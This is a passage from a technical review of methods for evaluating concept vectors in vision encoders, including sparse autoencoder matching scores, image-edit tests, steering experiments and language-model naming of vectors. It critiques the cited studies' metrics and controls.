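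Debole and colleagues then trained several bottlenecks with the same list of concepts. On birds, a bottleneck trained on human labels had an F1 score of 0.69 for species and an AUROC of 0.91 for concepts. Label-free CBM, which learns from CLIP's similarities, had nearly the same F1 score, 0.68, but a concept AUROC of only 0.25. VLG-CBM, which uses Grounding DINO, had an F1 score of 0.60 and a concept AUROC of 0.79. An ordinary AUROC of 0.25 would mean that images without a concept usually scored higher than images with it. That seems unlikely for CLIP, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact values. Some of these methods also retrain the encoder, so the results don't describe frozen encoders alone.

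Human labels did not prevent leakage. The researchers measured leakage by testing how well a classifier could predict the class from the concepts least related to it, compared with one given the true labels for those concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage when predicting gender from faces was 0.41 with human labels and 0.92 for VLG-CBM.

### Concepts that nobody annotated

A comparison with labels can only test for concepts that someone has labelled. Delzer and Bender ran into this limit when they clustered the heatmaps. In one version of the tissue images, the clustering picked out a few images with a black bar across them instead of separating the images from the two hospitals. In CelebA, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. They had no labels for black bars or background colours, so they could not measure how well a correction for either would work.

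An unsupervised method might find a vector that is active exactly when the black bar is present. Because the bar appeared only on healthy tissue in those images, the vector would have perfect precision and very low recall for "healthy tissue" when compared with the available labels. It would look like a poor detector of healthy tissue even though it detects black bars perfectly. The same could be true of some of Doumanoglou and colleagues' vectors with high precision and low recall.

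A vector with an excellent score can still represent the wrong concept for the same reason. If every photograph of a building in a collection had sky in the upper corner and no other photograph did, a vector for that patch of sky would match the label "building" perfectly. This kind of error is possible even with the detailed bird attribute lists that researchers match to SAE vectors. ICON's unexplained share, which was about 22% of the output's variance for a network that estimates age from brain scans, can be a sign that a concept may be missing from the list. But it could also come from a listed concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

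## Changing one concept and watching the response

Editing a photograph can show whether a vector responds to buildings or to the sky that always appears above them. The researcher removes the building, keeps the sky, and checks whether the coefficient falls. Comparing coefficients with labels cannot distinguish the two. The edit is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher chooses what changes and can leave the building's usual surroundings as they are.

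Researchers test whether a vector responds to its concept by changing that concept in the image and measuring the vector's coefficient. They also move the embedding along the vector and run the rest of the model to see whether the direction affects the output.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can edit existing photographs. For synCUB, the generator receives a photograph of a bird from CUB and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, with the instruction to change nothing else. Each edit replaces one attribute (solid) with another (spotted). For synCOCO, the generator removes every instance of one kind of object, such as all the umbrellas, from an MS COCO scene. The researchers didn't add objects because a car in place of a table, for example, would look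 implausible. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 bird pairs covering 43 attributes and 2,534 scene pairs covering 79 of the 80 object categories.

Their bird edits follow *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark that tests concept bottleneck models on generated birds with unusual attributes. People recognised the substituted attribute 94.0% of the time, and the best model 45.7%. On ordinary CUB photographs, such models had been up to 96.7% accurate. One model detected the new attribute in only 11.2% of images but correctly marked the old one absent in 91.6%, perhaps because it tended to mark everything absent. A fair test therefore needs additions as well as removals. However, SUB compares different birds, so it cannot show how one image's coefficients respond to an edit.

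Klotz and colleagues fitted SAEs to whole-image embeddings from frozen CLIP and DINOv2 encoders. They compared TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 32 active vectors per image, as well as JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each vector and set coefficients below it to zero. The dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 vectors, and the smallest had fewer vectors than the embeddings have dimensions.

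### Matching vectors to attributes

Before testing whether the vector for "striped belly" responds to an edit, someone has to decide which vector that is. Klotz and colleagues treat a vector as active on an image if its coefficient is above zero, and use F1 to compare the images on which it is active with the images that have the attribute. Because of splitting, one attribute may need several vectors. Their procedure, fully-binary matching pursuit (FBMP), builds a small group for each attribute:

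1. Choose the vector that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Set aside the images on which this vector is active.
3. Choose the vector that best matches the remaining images with the attribute, and add it to the group. The group counts as active whenever at least one of its vectors is.
4. Repeat until the group's F1 stops improving or the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

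Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped belly:

| Vector | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

FBMP chooses A first and sets aside images 1 and 2. B covers both of the remaining striped images, so FBMP adds it to the group, which raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.89.

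Choosing each vector by F1 can lead to a poor group. Suppose there is also a vector C, active on images 1 to 7. Its F1 is 0.73, higher than A's, so the procedure would choose C and then stop, because adding A or B would change nothing. A later vector can fill in images that an earlier one missed, but no later vector can remove a false positive. The researchers therefore prefer a score that gives more weight to precision P than to recall R:

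F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), with β = 0.5

By this measure A scores 0.83 and C scores 0.63, so the procedure starts with A and ends with the better group.

The overall MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. Even an untrained SAE scores higher with a larger dictionary, because 4,096 random vectors are more likely than 128 to include one that fits a label by chance. The researchers therefore subtract this untrained score when they compare dictionary sizes. Choosing complementary vectors also raises the score. On MS COCO, with groups of ten from a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 vectors, FBMP scored 0.40 above the untrained baseline, compared with 0.16 for the ten vectors with the highest individual F1.

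On CUB, every type of SAE matched the attribute labels much less closely than linear probes trained on those labels did. The embeddings contain attribute information that the SAEs don't isolate in a few vectors.

### Scoring the response to an edit

For each pair of images, Klotz and colleagues check whether the matched groups switch on or off. Let g be 1 if a group is active and 0 if it is not. The response of the group for the added attribute is

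δ_add = g_add(after) − g_add(before)

which is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. They define δ_rem in the same way for the removed attribute. With Δ for the averages over all pairs, the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose that in 100 edits from solid to striped, the "striped" group switches on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" group switches off 45 times and on 5 times. Then Δ_add is 0.55, Δ_rem is −0.40 and the TAPAScore is 0.95. The maximum score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, whose edits add nothing. Vectors that switch at random score about zero because changes in opposite directions cancel.

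The score ignores the size of a change. If a coefficient falls from 5 to 0.1, the vector is still active, so it counts as unresponsive. This makes the score less suitable for dense methods such as PCA, whose coefficients are rarely exactly zero.

### Better matches and weaker responses

For SAEs fitted to CLIP embeddings of birds, larger dictionaries had the following effects, using groups of up to three vectors:

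| SAE type | Match with CUB labels | Response to synCUB edits |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 vectors, then worse | Similar pattern to the match |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 vectors, then worse | Similar pattern to the match |
| TopK | Improves up to 2,048 vectors | Best at small sizes, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | Improves from 256 to 4,096 vectors | Roughly stable |

A TopK dictionary with 2,048 vectors matches the labels best, but much smaller ones respond better to the edits. On MS COCO, the match with the labels improved with size for every type of dictionary and mostly levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 vectors. The response to the edits improved up to about the same size, then declined for TopK and BatchTopK, while for JumpReLU it declined only at 4,096 vectors. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 vectors but responded less well than the others overall.

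Across SAE types and sizes, match and response were positively correlated on synCUB, the bird dataset. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single vectors. The paper's introduction describes the two scores as positively correlated, but this is true only on synCUB.

One reason for the difference may be that a larger dictionary has more vectors for the settings in which an object usually appears. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 vectors, the single vector that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball. Such a vector can match the labels well if many of the balls in the collection are tennis balls. But it entangles the object with its setting, so it will probably stay active when the ball is removed and the court, the player and the racket remain.

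The decline for BatchTopK and Matryoshka on CUB may instead come from overfitting, since larger dictionaries of these two types also reconstructed test images of birds less accurately. With DINOv2 as the encoder, larger dictionaries generally lost less of their response, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but these differences make it hard to name a size that would suit other encoders and images.

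### Can a score recognise an untrained dictionary?

A useful measure of interpretability should give a low score to an SAE that has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared their trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random coefficients. MATCHScore was clearly lower in both cases, and TAPAScore was nearly zero. One of the other scores they tried separated trained from untrained SAEs on MS COCO but not on CUB. Another, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

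The monosemanticity score also changed little. It comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, and measures how similar the images that activate a vector are to one another. Let aₙ be the vector's coefficient for image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity of images n and m in a separate encoder. Then

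MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a vector is active on two koalas with coefficients of 1 and on a laptop with a coefficient of 0.5. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the laptop, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5.

The score agrees fairly well with people's impressions. Pach and colleagues showed 71 people pairs of image grids, where each grid held the 16 images that most activated one vector, and asked which grid looked more focused on one thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring grid in 79% of 1,000 questions, and in 93.5% of those where the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9. But people were judging whether the images looked alike, which isn't the same as whether the vector represents one concept. A vector for stripes that is active on zebras, shirts and fish would get a low score, while the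 tennis vector would probably get a high one.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar weakness on satellite embeddings with a stricter control. They froze a random dictionary and trained only the SAE's encoder to use it. The baseline is 0.262, the score on their images of a vector that is equally active everywhere. On one set of embeddings, the random dictionary averaged 0.437 and the trained ones 0.463 to 0.472, so the random dictionary achieved 83–87% of the trained dictionaries' gain over the baseline. On a second set it achieved 64–66%. The average score separated trained from random dictionaries, but most of the gain came from sparsity rather than from learning the right vectors. The highest score in each dictionary did not reliably separate them.

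There are also two versions of the formula. The one printed in the paper by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of image pairs, while the released code, which Benson and colleagues follow, divides by the total weight, as above. The printed version would give a very low score to any vector that is active on few images, however similar those images are. This may be why Chiaburu and colleagues obtained values of only 0.0004 to 0.106 for their 27 SAEs. For every combination of encoder and image collection, the sparsest SAE had the lowest value, as would be expected with the printed formula. Their use of patch embeddings could also have lowered the scores. If they used the printed formula, the weak correlations they found between this score and others would be partly an effect of sparsity.

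### Flaws in the edits and the labels

A flawed edit can make a vector look either worse or better than it is. If part of an umbrella remains, a good umbrella vector stays active and seems unresponsive to the edit. If the generator changes the background along with the umbrella, a vector for the background may seem to respond to umbrellas.

Klotz and colleagues looked for such flaws by using a classifier to flag doubtful pairs and by inspecting pairs by hand. For synCOCO, they also inspected all 2,504 pairs the classifier had passed and rejected 36% of them, mostly because the object was not completely gone. For synCUB, they inspected only the flagged pairs and removed about 8% of them. In a later blind check of 300 synCUB pairs, they rejected 21% of the flagged pairs and 11% of the unflagged ones, so slightly more than a tenth of the final set may be flawed.

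Random flaws should lower the scores of all SAEs by similar amounts, so comparisons between SAEs are more reliable than the scores themselves. A systematic flaw would be more serious. The first image in each pair is a photograph and the second comes from the generator, so the activation of a vector that detects traces of the generator could change in every pair. Using the generator to reproduce photographs without any edits would show how large this effect is.

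The researchers measured how often the groups for unedited attributes switched on or off. The average was 21% on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO, which they regard as low. But CUB has 312 attributes, so at 21%, editing one attribute would change about 65 other readings. Some of these changes are expected, because attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow crown" may share a vector for yellow. The percentages count changes in both directions, so they are not directly comparable with TAPAScore, where opposite changes cancel.

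The method also depends on the labels, because they determine which vectors the edits test. The vectors that matched "orange upperparts" were most active on orange birds, but in three of the four top images the orange was on the underside. If these vectors simply represent orange, editing a bird's back would be a poor test of them. For "purple underparts", which are rare in CUB, none of the four top images had the attribute.

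### Moving the embedding instead of the image

*Line of Sight* (2025) tests whether the rest of a model uses a vector by steering, which means moving the activations along the vector and observing the output. The steering vector is the average embedding of one class minus that of another, and the test is whether a model that describes images starts to mention the first class when given an image of the second. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) removes each embedding's component along the vector for concept A and adds a component along the vector for concept B. It treats how often the model then outputs B as evidence that the model uses the vectors.

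Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA by inserting an SAE after its CLIP encoder and setting one coefficient to the same value at every patch. They gave the model a white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the coefficient of a "pencil" vector, the poem gradually became one about pencils. When they lowered the coefficient of a "knife" vector, the model first called the knives in a photograph wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the strawberries.

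A more systematic test of steering compares the model's one-word description of an image with the 16 images that most activated the steered vector. On a white image, steering each of 1,000 vectors in turn raised the average CLIP similarity between the word and these images from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so steering moved the answers from about a quarter of the way up this range to about three quarters. The test is useful because it needs no label and checks whether a vector's effect on the output agrees with the images that activate it. It is less useful for detecting mixtures, because if those images show sky and clouds together, the answers "sky" and "clouds" will both count as similar.

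### Turning male gorillas into female ones

A steering experiment needs controls, since a large enough push in any direction will change a model's output. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) used two in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, which studied a DINOv3 encoder they had fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas in photographs from the wild. The fine-tuning used only each animal's identity, not its sex or age. Linear probes could still predict both from the encoder's activations, with AUROCs of up to 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age on gorillas that were not used to train the probes or fine-tune the encoder.

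To test whether the encoder uses sex to recognise gorillas, the researchers changed the activations at every position of the ninth layer:

x′ = x ± αv

Here v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. After the push, the remaining layers were run and the five most similar photographs of other gorillas were retrieved. The recorded result was the gorilla that appeared most often among the five. Photographs of the same gorilla had to be left out because they cluster so tightly that the push would otherwise have no effect.

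At a strength of 16, 24% of the photographs switched from matching a gorilla of the same sex to matching one of the opposite sex. Pushes of the same strength along five random directions switched fewer than 4%, so the effect depends on the direction as well as the size of the push. The second control tested whether the final embeddings still looked normal. The researchers counted an embedding as degraded if it was farther from its nearest neighbour than 99% of unsteered photographs were from theirs. Fewer than 1% were degraded at a strength of 16, but nearly all were at 64, so the larger effects of strong pushes provide little evidence about whether the direction represents sex.

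For age, steering had a substantial effect only at strengths that also degraded many embeddings. The probes for sex and age were almost equally accurate, but the evidence that the encoder uses the direction is clear only for sex. This result doesn't prove that the encoder ignores age. The researchers suggest that gorillas of similar age form tighter clusters, which makes it hard to move a photograph from one cluster to another without leaving the normal region.

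The random control is also fairly easy to beat, because a random direction may lie mostly along dimensions that the encoder hardly uses. The direction between two arbitrary groups of gorillas, each with the same mix of sexes, would be a harder control. However, 24% may underestimate the effect of sex. The researchers chose the probe's direction because the difference of class means reached an AUROC of only 0.77. But AUROC measures how well a direction separates the sexes, and the difference of means may still be closer to the direction along which the embeddings change with sex, as it was for Pahde and colleagues. Steering with each vector separately would show which works better here.

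### Correcting a classifier through its concept scores

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an SAE that lets people edit concepts they have chosen in advance. A vision-language model scores whether each concept, such as "beard", is present in an image, and a segmentation model produces a mask showing where it is. The SAE learns to predict the scores and masks from a vision model's activations, then to reconstruct the activations from those predictions. A separate set of unlabelled vectors represents whatever the named concepts leave out.

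The masks seem to keep the named concepts in the right place. On CelebA, where all the named concepts were facial, the reconstruction error was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large in the background as on the face. For a comparable method without masks, the two errors were about equal.

The researchers then tried to correct classifiers that had misclassified a person's gender. They set the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men classified as women, and to 0 for women classified as men. They rebuilt the activations from the edited scores and passed them to the rest of the classifier. Many predictions changed to the correct gender, especially after edits to the deeper layers of a vision transformer. In a ResNet-18, edits to both early and late layers worked well.

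Ding and colleagues interpret this as evidence that weak concept scores caused the errors. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it has no random-direction control and concentrates on photographs that the classifier got wrong. Any push towards "male" will correct a man classified as a woman, whether it adds a beard, short hair or a general impression of maleness. Applying the same push to correctly classified women would probably create new errors. Two useful comparisons would be setting an irrelevant score, such as one for glasses, and rebuilding the activations without changing any scores, since the reconstruction itself may alter some predictions. The scores also contain mistakes made by the models that supplied the labels and masks, as the researchers acknowledge.

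### Why a successful push doesn't confirm the label

In the stripes and water example, a direction with the wrong label can still produce the expected response. Suppose a classifier's "zebra" score depends only on stripes, so that it equals w₁·x with w₁ = (1, −0.75). Moving the embedding by d₁ = (1, 0), the writing direction for stripes, raises the score by 1. Moving it by the mixture d₁ + d₂ = (1.6, 0.8) also raises the score by 1.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 1. This is the result expected of a direction labelled "striped", even though the mixture also adds a full unit of water. The test does rule out some wrong labels. For example, it would show that d₂, the direction for water, is not "striped", because moving by d₂ alone leaves the score unchanged.

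A second output that depends on water would reveal the mixture. De Senneville and colleagues apply this idea to models that answer questions about images. They steer an object towards a new attribute, then check whether the model's answers about unrelated attributes have changed. Weaker steering changes fewer answers of any kind, so they first adjust the strength for each method until steering succeeds 40% of the time. Without such a check, a success rate doesn't show how many other concepts the vector contains. The check covers only the attributes included in the questions.

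The direction for "female" in the gorilla study may be a mixture of this kind. In photographs of females nursing an infant, maps of the evidence for "female" often highlighted the infant as well as the mother. Even if the direction partly represents the presence of an infant, steering along it could still lead the encoder to pictures of females, because females are the ones holding infants, so successful steering would not rule out a mixture. Editing the photographs could test for one. If removing the infant and leaving the mother unchanged lowered the reading for "female", the direction would partly represent infants.

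## Names given by models and judged by people

A concept direction learned without labels has no name. Annotations can supply one only if someone has labelled the concept it represents, so researchers increasingly use models trained on text, which have a far larger vocabulary than any set of labels. The names these models produce are guesses, and a wrong name can seem to fit a few example images.

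### The word with the closest embedding

For CLIP, the simplest method embeds each word in a large vocabulary and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the concept vector. This compares a writing direction (the concept vector) with a reading direction (the text embedding), which is the right comparison for naming because it finds the word whose score rises most when the image embedding moves along the concept vector. In the stripes and water example, the reading directions, scaled to length 1, are (0.8, −0.6) for "striped" and (0, 1) for "water". The vector d₁ = (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 with "striped" and 0 with "water", so it is named correctly. The mixture d₁ + d₂ has a similarity of 0.45 with both words, but the method still returns only one.

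The gap between CLIP's image and text cones, which SpLiCE reduces by centring both, can distort the ranking, especially if the concept vector contains part of the average image embedding. That part is closer to some words than to others, so it favours the same words for every vector that contains it. Adding the same constant to every text embedding would not affect the ranking, because every word's dot product with the concept vector would change by the same amount. The shared part of the text embeddings also compresses the similarities into a narrow range, which makes it hard to tell a good match from the least bad one.

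Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, found a further problem with Matryoshka SAEs. They fitted 8,192 vectors to CLIP's patch embeddings, after smoothing them so that patches with similar content have more similar embeddings. Naming each vector after the closest word worked well for the general vectors at the start of the dictionary but failed for the specific ones that follow. A vector for baked potatoes was named "Inspiron", a line of laptops. The specific vectors only add what the general ones leave out. The embedding of a baked potato is roughly a "potatoes" vector plus a correction, and the correction alone isn't close to any sensible word.

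Their remedy is to add the general vectors back before looking for a word. Vector i counts as a parent of vector j if it is active in at least 75% of the patches where j is active, with each patch weighted by j's coefficient. The method then names the sum

v = b + 1.33 (aⱼdⱼ + Σᵢ cᵢaᵢdᵢ)

where b is the constant vector that the SAE's decoder adds, the sum runs over the parents, and cᵢ is the weighted share of j's patches in which parent i is active. The numbers aⱼ and aᵢ are average coefficients over the 30 patches where j is strongest. The sum therefore approximates the embedding of a typical patch that activates j. This gives more sensible names, but they describe the whole patch. A vector that responds only to the wrinkled skin of a baked potato would probably also be called "baked potato".

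Wittenmayer and colleagues showed online workers the five strongest images for each of 908 vectors, with the active regions highlighted, and asked for a description of one or two words. CFM's names were significantly more similar to these descriptions than names drawn at random from the same dictionary. This is a weak test, because a related but wrong name, such as "racket" for a vector that represents tennis balls, would also be more similar than a random one.

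In a second test, GPT-5-mini judged whether an image contained the ten concepts that CFM ranked highest for it. The share it judged present was 42.8 percentage points higher than for random names, compared with 26.2 and 20.4 points for two earlier methods. The test detects names of things that are absent from the image, but it can't distinguish an object from its usual surroundings, so a vector for tennis courts that was named "tennis racket" would usually pass.

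The names of specific vectors also depend on finding the right parents. GPT-5.5 labeled both vectors coherent in 727 of 1,000 parent–child pairs. It identified a clear general-to-specific order in 376 pairs, and that order matched CFM's in 300, which is 80% of the clear cases but only 30% of all pairs.

### Reading a vector through a language decoder

Some models answer questions about images by passing the output of a vision encoder to a language model, called the decoder. In Decoder-as-a-Probe, de Senneville and colleagues fix a question, such as which word best describes the colour of an object, and approximate the decoder by a linear function. The score of word t is

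score(t) = uₜ · J(v − v₀)

Here v is the average embedding of the object's patches, and v₀ is the average of v over a few sample images. The matrix J describes how the decoder's internal state responds to small changes in v, and uₜ is the vector the decoder uses to score word t. Every word in the decoder's vocabulary therefore has a reading direction, Jᵀuₜ, which can be computed without labelled images.

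De Senneville and colleagues use this formula to read objects and patches. Because it is linear, it could also rank words for a concept vector d by the size of uₜ · Jd. The name would then depend on the question, so the method might call a vector for water "blue" if the question is about colour and "liquid" if it is about material. A question about colour would also produce a colour for a vector unrelated to colour.

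The linear approximation is less accurate than the full model. When choosing among 27 colours it had not been fitted on, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 72%. With a larger choice of words, its first answer matched the full model's in 28% to 38% of cases, depending on the type of question, and its top five included the full model's answer in 52% to 65%. Some of the misses were close, such as "vehicle" for "car", so a list of five words would be a safer description of a vector than a single name.

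### Replacing a vector with its name

A multimodal language model can also look at the images that activate a vector most strongly and summarise what they share. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, build a concept bottleneck from such summaries. Their method, PCBM-ReD, works as follows:

1. Fit an SAE to CLIP's image embeddings and select the strongest images for each vector.
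2. Have a multimodal model describe the features in each image that help to identify its class, and have a language model turn the descriptions into candidate names.
3. Remove candidates that are hard to see, don't help to distinguish the classes, or describe a shortcut such as the background.
4. From the remaining names, select one at a time those whose text embeddings best rebuild the image embeddings.
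5. Rebuild each image embedding from a few of these text embeddings, discard the remainder, and train a linear classifier on the result.

The method doesn't use the SAE's vectors after step 2. Each coefficient in the finished classifier is tied to a word, as in SpLiCE, but no longer to the vector that the SAE found. Suppose that vector mixed stripes with water, and its summary was "striped". The classifier would then use CLIP's text embedding for "striped", and its explanations would not show the mixture, although the encoder's embeddings haven't changed. This may suit someone who wants a readable classifier, but it hides the mixture from anyone who wants to know how the encoder represents stripes.

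The filter in step 3 removes more evidence of this kind. If the SAE finds a vector for the water behind ducks, the method discards it because its name describes a background. Information about the water can still reach the classifier through other text embeddings, whose names don't mention water.

The swap reduces accuracy only slightly. Over 11 classification tasks, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the raw embeddings and 85.7% for LaBo, a bottleneck that uses phrases written by a language model. As with other bottlenecks, this accuracy doesn't show that the names are right. A more direct test of the swap would correlate each SAE coefficient with the coefficient of the text embedding that replaced it, across new images. A low correlation would mean that the name didn't capture what the vector measured.

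### Fixing the words before the fit

The language-anchored decomposition of Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, begins with the names. For each class, GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" for cats. To locate them, the method draws a small red circle at each position of a grid on the image, and CLIP compares every circled version with every phrase. The similarities form a matrix S with a row for each position and a column for each phrase. The method then looks for non-negative concept vectors, the columns of W, that minimise

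½‖A − SWᵀ‖²

where A holds the frozen classifier's activations at the same positions. This is NMF with the coefficients fixed in advance.

For a new image, the method keeps W and calculates new coefficients from the activations alone, without CLIP, so the coefficient for "pointy ears" need not be high where CLIP would find pointy ears. If CLIP's maps covered the whole head, the vector named "pointy ears" would represent heads. Akash and colleagues found that the coefficients differed noticeably from CLIP's original similarities, and they take this as evidence that the classifier's activations determine which concepts remain, but the same difference would appear if the vectors had come to represent something other than the concepts they were named for.

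They evaluated the vectors by adding the most important concepts back one by one (insertion) and by removing them (deletion). Higher scores mean that the prediction recovers faster or degrades faster. These are the results for a ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Same method with learned coefficients | 0.942 | 0.507 |
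| FACE (NMF trained to preserve the classifier's output) | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT (NMF) | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE (NMF) | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The first two rows show that CLIP's maps lead to vectors with more influence on the classifier. As with EZPC, shuffling the names would leave the scores unchanged, so the scores don't show that the names are correct. Repeating the fit with phrases for a different class would test how much the words contribute.

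The maps had problems in other tests. On photographs of skin lesions, the deletion score fell to 0.418, and most named concepts appeared on the lesion's border or the surrounding skin rather than inside the lesion, where much of the diagnostic evidence lies. On a vision transformer, the deletion score was 0.02, and "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. That score is misleading because the classifier uses a separate whole-image embedding, which the deletion doesn't change. The poor maps are a more serious concern than the low score for anyone applying the method to other transformers, such as DINOv2.

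### Why the strongest images mislead

A correct name for a vector should predict which images activate it, including images not used to choose the name. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests names this way. GPT-4.1 names a vector from example images. It then receives only the name and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the vector, and classifies each image by whether the name applies. The researchers compare these answers with the vector's activity.

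Many naming methods use only the images with the highest coefficients, which show just one end of the vector's range. Suppose a vector measures the amount of stripes in an image. Zebra images have the most, so they fill the top ten. "Striped", "zebra", "black-and-white animal" and "African grassland" all describe these ten images equally well. Images outside the top ten would narrow the choice. A striped shirt with a moderate coefficient would rule out every name except "striped", and a grassland with no zebras and a coefficient of zero would rule out "African grassland".

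Meissen and colleagues measured the effect by varying which active images GPT-4.1 saw, along with inactive ones for contrast. The table shows the average F1 score of the names for SAE vectors, in three collections:

| Active images shown | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
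| Random choice from the top 50% | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Random choice from the top 90% | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 67% by the usual formula, so these scores are modest. But it would give a precision of only 50%. Precision reached 70% to 72% with the best settings and random contrasting images, so the names contain information.

For tissue and satellite images, names were worst when they were based on the images that activated a vector most strongly. One vector for weakly stained tissue was most active on empty slides, which have no stain because they have no tissue. For faces, using more strongly activating images improved the names, perhaps because the face images are all computer-rendered and include few such outliers.

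The researchers also generated contrasting images. They moved an embedding up and down along the concept vector and used a diffusion model to turn both versions into pictures, ideally of the same face with and without glasses. For faces, this gave an F1 of 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for contrasts chosen at random from real inactive images. Generated contrasts scored lower than random ones for tissue (60.5% against 68.4%) and satellite images (65.2% against 69.6%). Glasses are easy to remove from a face, but it is unclear what a picture of open water should become without the water. The advantage for faces disappeared when Qwen3-VL chose the names (64.7% against 66.9%). As with steering, moving along a vector that mixes stripes with water changes both, so a generated pair won't show which one should be in the name.

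A wrong name can also score well. Meissen and colleagues fitted probes to 14 labelled attributes of the faces and had GPT-4.1 name the resulting vectors. Its names scored 85.2%, close to the true labels' 88.2%. Yet it named the "red lipstick" vector "dark/black lipstick" and the "dark hair" vector "visible natural hair (no head coverings)". If most people without a hat in the test images have dark hair, the two hair descriptions select nearly the same faces. Telling them apart requires test images that fit only one of them, such as blond people without hats.

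### Predicting activity square by square

Chiaburu and colleagues test names in more detail, by predicting how active a vector is in each part of an image. They adapted the autointerpretability score from research on language models. It has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on patch embeddings.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have the model LLaVA write a caption for each square.
3. Take the ten images with the highest average activity for a vector. Give a language model the captions from five of them, together with the vector's activity in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the active squares have in common.
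4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions from the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity in each square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

The score for an SAE is the average over the 200 vectors with the highest average activity among those active often enough. It is therefore weak evidence about vectors that are rarely active.

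An incomplete name can still score well. In one published example, the language model explained a vector as responding to green vegetation, and the explanation scored 0.76. But in the data the model had received, the vector's activity was 6 for a square of blue sky with clouds and 5 for a square of grass. The vector may respond to natural backgrounds in general. "Green vegetation" would still predict its activity well if most backgrounds in the test images are green.

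As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions among the squares. For an SAE on DINOv2 embeddings of CUB's birds, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the captions matching their squares. However, this control doesn't test the names, because even a perfect name can't predict activity from captions that belong to other squares. Swapping the names between vectors while keeping the captions in place would show how much of the score comes from the right name.

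A low score can also arise because the captions leave out the detail that a vector responds to, or because the language model explains the vector badly. The explanations in the study often relied on generic words, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute a low score to the vector alone.

### A user study with two vectors

To test whether the score agrees with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and excluded those who gave no description or only a very vague one, leaving 16. For each of two vectors, one for branches and one for water, participants saw five images with the activity marked as low, medium or high in every square, described the concept, and then predicted the activity in ten more images. They saw the images instead of captions.

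The vector was active somewhere in 14 of the 20 test images. Across these 14, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' average scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true correlation could be close to zero or very strong. Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats the 14 images as independent although they come from only two vectors.

The correlation suggests that images which are difficult for the language model tend to be difficult for people too, perhaps because the branches are thin or partly hidden. It doesn't show whether the score distinguishes interpretable vectors from uninterpretable ones, which is the score's purpose. The study has only two data points for that. The language model scored 0.88 for water and 0.66 for branches, and people scored 0.63 and 0.51. Both scored higher for water, but two unrelated scores would also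 put two vectors in the same order half the time.

Most participants could name a concept for both vectors, so the study can't show how the score behaves for a vector with no clear concept. Excluding participants who gave vague descriptions makes this harder to judge, since a vague description can be a sign that the vector is hard to interpret. Even for the branches vector, one participant thought it might relate to the bird's habitat or size. The study shows that the procedure can work on two clear examples, but it is too small to validate the score as a measure of interpretability.

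### Measures that seldom agree

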